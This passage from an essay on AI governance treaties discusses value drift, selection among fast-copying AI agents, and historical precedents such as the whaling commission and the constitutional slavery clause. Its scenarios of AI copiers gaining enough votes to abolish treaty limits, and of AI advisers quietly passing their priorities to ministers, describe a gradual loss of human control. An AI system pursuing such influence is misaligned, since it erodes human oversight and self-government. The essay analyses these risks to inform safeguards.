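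Preserving values exactly is a serious answer to drift inside a single mind or institution, but it does much less about selection between them. In the example with fast copiers, no agent's values change, and exact copying only ensures that each type produces more of the same type. An institution with steady values would help if it could also restrain everyone else. Finnveden and his coauthors imagine most of the world's economic and military powers setting up such an institution and equipping it to defend itself, which sounds a lot like the treaty bot that becomes a ruler. Exact preservation would also preserve mistakes, and METR's review suggests that nobody could yet be sure which goals they were preserving.

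Treaties might instead work on values directly, by changing what people consider acceptable. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas in war but had no inspectors. The political scientist Richard Price argues in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997) that international bans helped make gas seem uniquely shameful, and that this stigma helps explain why European armies didn't use it on the battlefield in the Second World War. Fear of retaliation was surely another reason. A stigma can also weaken when a country feels threatened, as happened with landmines in countries bordering Russia. Developers could train AI agents to respect a treaty's norms, but they would still have to check whether the training had worked.

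### When the members themselves change

The members' values can also drift until they no longer want the treaty. In 1946 whaling nations agreed to conserve whales so that their industry could continue. In 1982 the commission they had set up voted to suspend commercial whaling. The commission followed its rules, but public opinion had changed and countries with no whaling industry had joined. Japan left in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling. Many people would call the 1982 vote moral progress, while a Japanese whaler might say outsiders had captured the treaty.

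Voting rules can't prevent this, because the voters themselves change. Suppose an AI treaty allowed amendments by a two-thirds majority, with votes proportional to population. The fast copiers in the earlier example would have a third of the votes after about 390 periods, enough to block any tighter limits. After about 530, they would have two-thirds and could abolish the limits legally. Reserving the votes for human governments would help only as long as those governments made their own decisions. A minister who relies on AI advisers for every decision may pass on the advisers' priorities without noticing.

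A treaty's founders could try to make some rules impossible to amend, but they might protect the wrong things. The US Constitution barred any amendment before 1808 that would have let Congress ban the import of enslaved people. A treaty written in 1750 to preserve the values of the dominant powers would have protected slavery everywhere.

In principle, we might welcome changes in values that people reach through argument and evidence, and resist those that occur only because people who hold certain values multiply faster. Assadi discusses the possibility that values will converge as people learn more, since some moral disagreements rest on disagreements about facts. But the two kinds of change are hard to separate in practice. Abolition owed a great deal to moral argument, but also to slave revolts and shifts in economic and military power.

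It therefore seems safer for a treaty to limit how fast AI values can change, and to keep changes reversible, than to list the correct values. Members could require a delay before any large change in the systems that advise governments, keep older versions running for comparison, and give every restriction an expiry date. People who still wanted a reset would also need enough power to order one. The slavery clause had an expiry date, and Congress banned the trade from the first day it could, but by then traders had legally brought in tens of thousands more people.
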